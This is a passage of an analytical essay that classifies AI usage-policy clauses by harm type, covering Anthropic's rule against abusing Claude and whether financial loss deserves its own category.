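Many people find it absurd to ban abuse of an AI model. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* compares swearing at Claude to swearing at a broken toaster, and mocks people in the tech industry who felt squeamish when a computer kept printing the word "Ow". The serious objection behind the joke is that a model trained on human writing will produce human expressions of pain whether or not it feels any. Its complaints are therefore weak evidence that it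 suffers, though they don't rule it out.

Experiments on rude prompts don't help establish whether rudeness distresses a model. EconoTimes describes two, both of which measured only the quality of the answers. In one, ChatGPT-4o answered 84.8 percent of questions correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8 percent when they were very polite. In the other, rudeness often made answers worse.

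Enforcement is mild. Claude can end an abusive conversation, but the user can start a new one. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, notes that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning people for this. Anthropic could still do so, because it reserves the right to suspend anyone who breaks its rules.

Putting the clause in the remainder avoids having to decide whether models can suffer. If they can, it belongs under distress; otherwise, the only people it might protect are those a user would treat worse after getting used to mistreating a chatbot.

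### Whether financial loss should be a seventh kind

Losing money is one of the most common ways people end up worse off, but it is not a separate category among the six kinds. DeepSeek's terms do cover economic damage, since they forbid dangerous uses that may seriously harm "physical health, psychology, society, or the economy". Some safety benchmarks also have a category for economic harm.

Ten clauses in the four policies mainly protect people other than the provider from losing money or property. This count excludes copyright clauses, which also concern the owner's loss of control over the work.

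| Subject | Clauses (own count) | Where they count now |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, deceptive products and predatory schemes | 6 | Deception |
| Counterfeit or stolen goods, and destruction of property | 2 | Violation of rights |
| Gambling and unlawful financial business | 2 | Remainder |

Moving all ten to a new kind would make that kind about 6 percent of the average policy, slightly more than distress, and would lower deception's share from 18 to 14 percent.

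The best argument for a seventh kind is that some losses involve neither lies nor theft. Suppose a man builds a betting program with ChatGPT and loses his savings at a licensed casino that publishes its odds. Nobody deceived him or took anything without his consent, so his loss fits none of the six kinds, although OpenAI has a rule against what he did. Bad investment advice can cost just as much. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review personal recommendations to buy or sell particular investments, surely mainly to protect the client's money.

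Fraud is the difficulty because it accounts for most of the ten clauses. The sorting procedure classifies fraud as deception regardless of what the victim loses, so keeping that rule would leave only four clauses in the new kind. Making an exception only for financial losses would be inconsistent, because a fake investment would then be classified by its effect, while a fake cancer cure would still be classified by its method.

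A better solution is to record financial loss as a secondary kind. Fraud would remain under deception, but readers interested in economic harm could find all ten clauses together, including the two now in the remainder.
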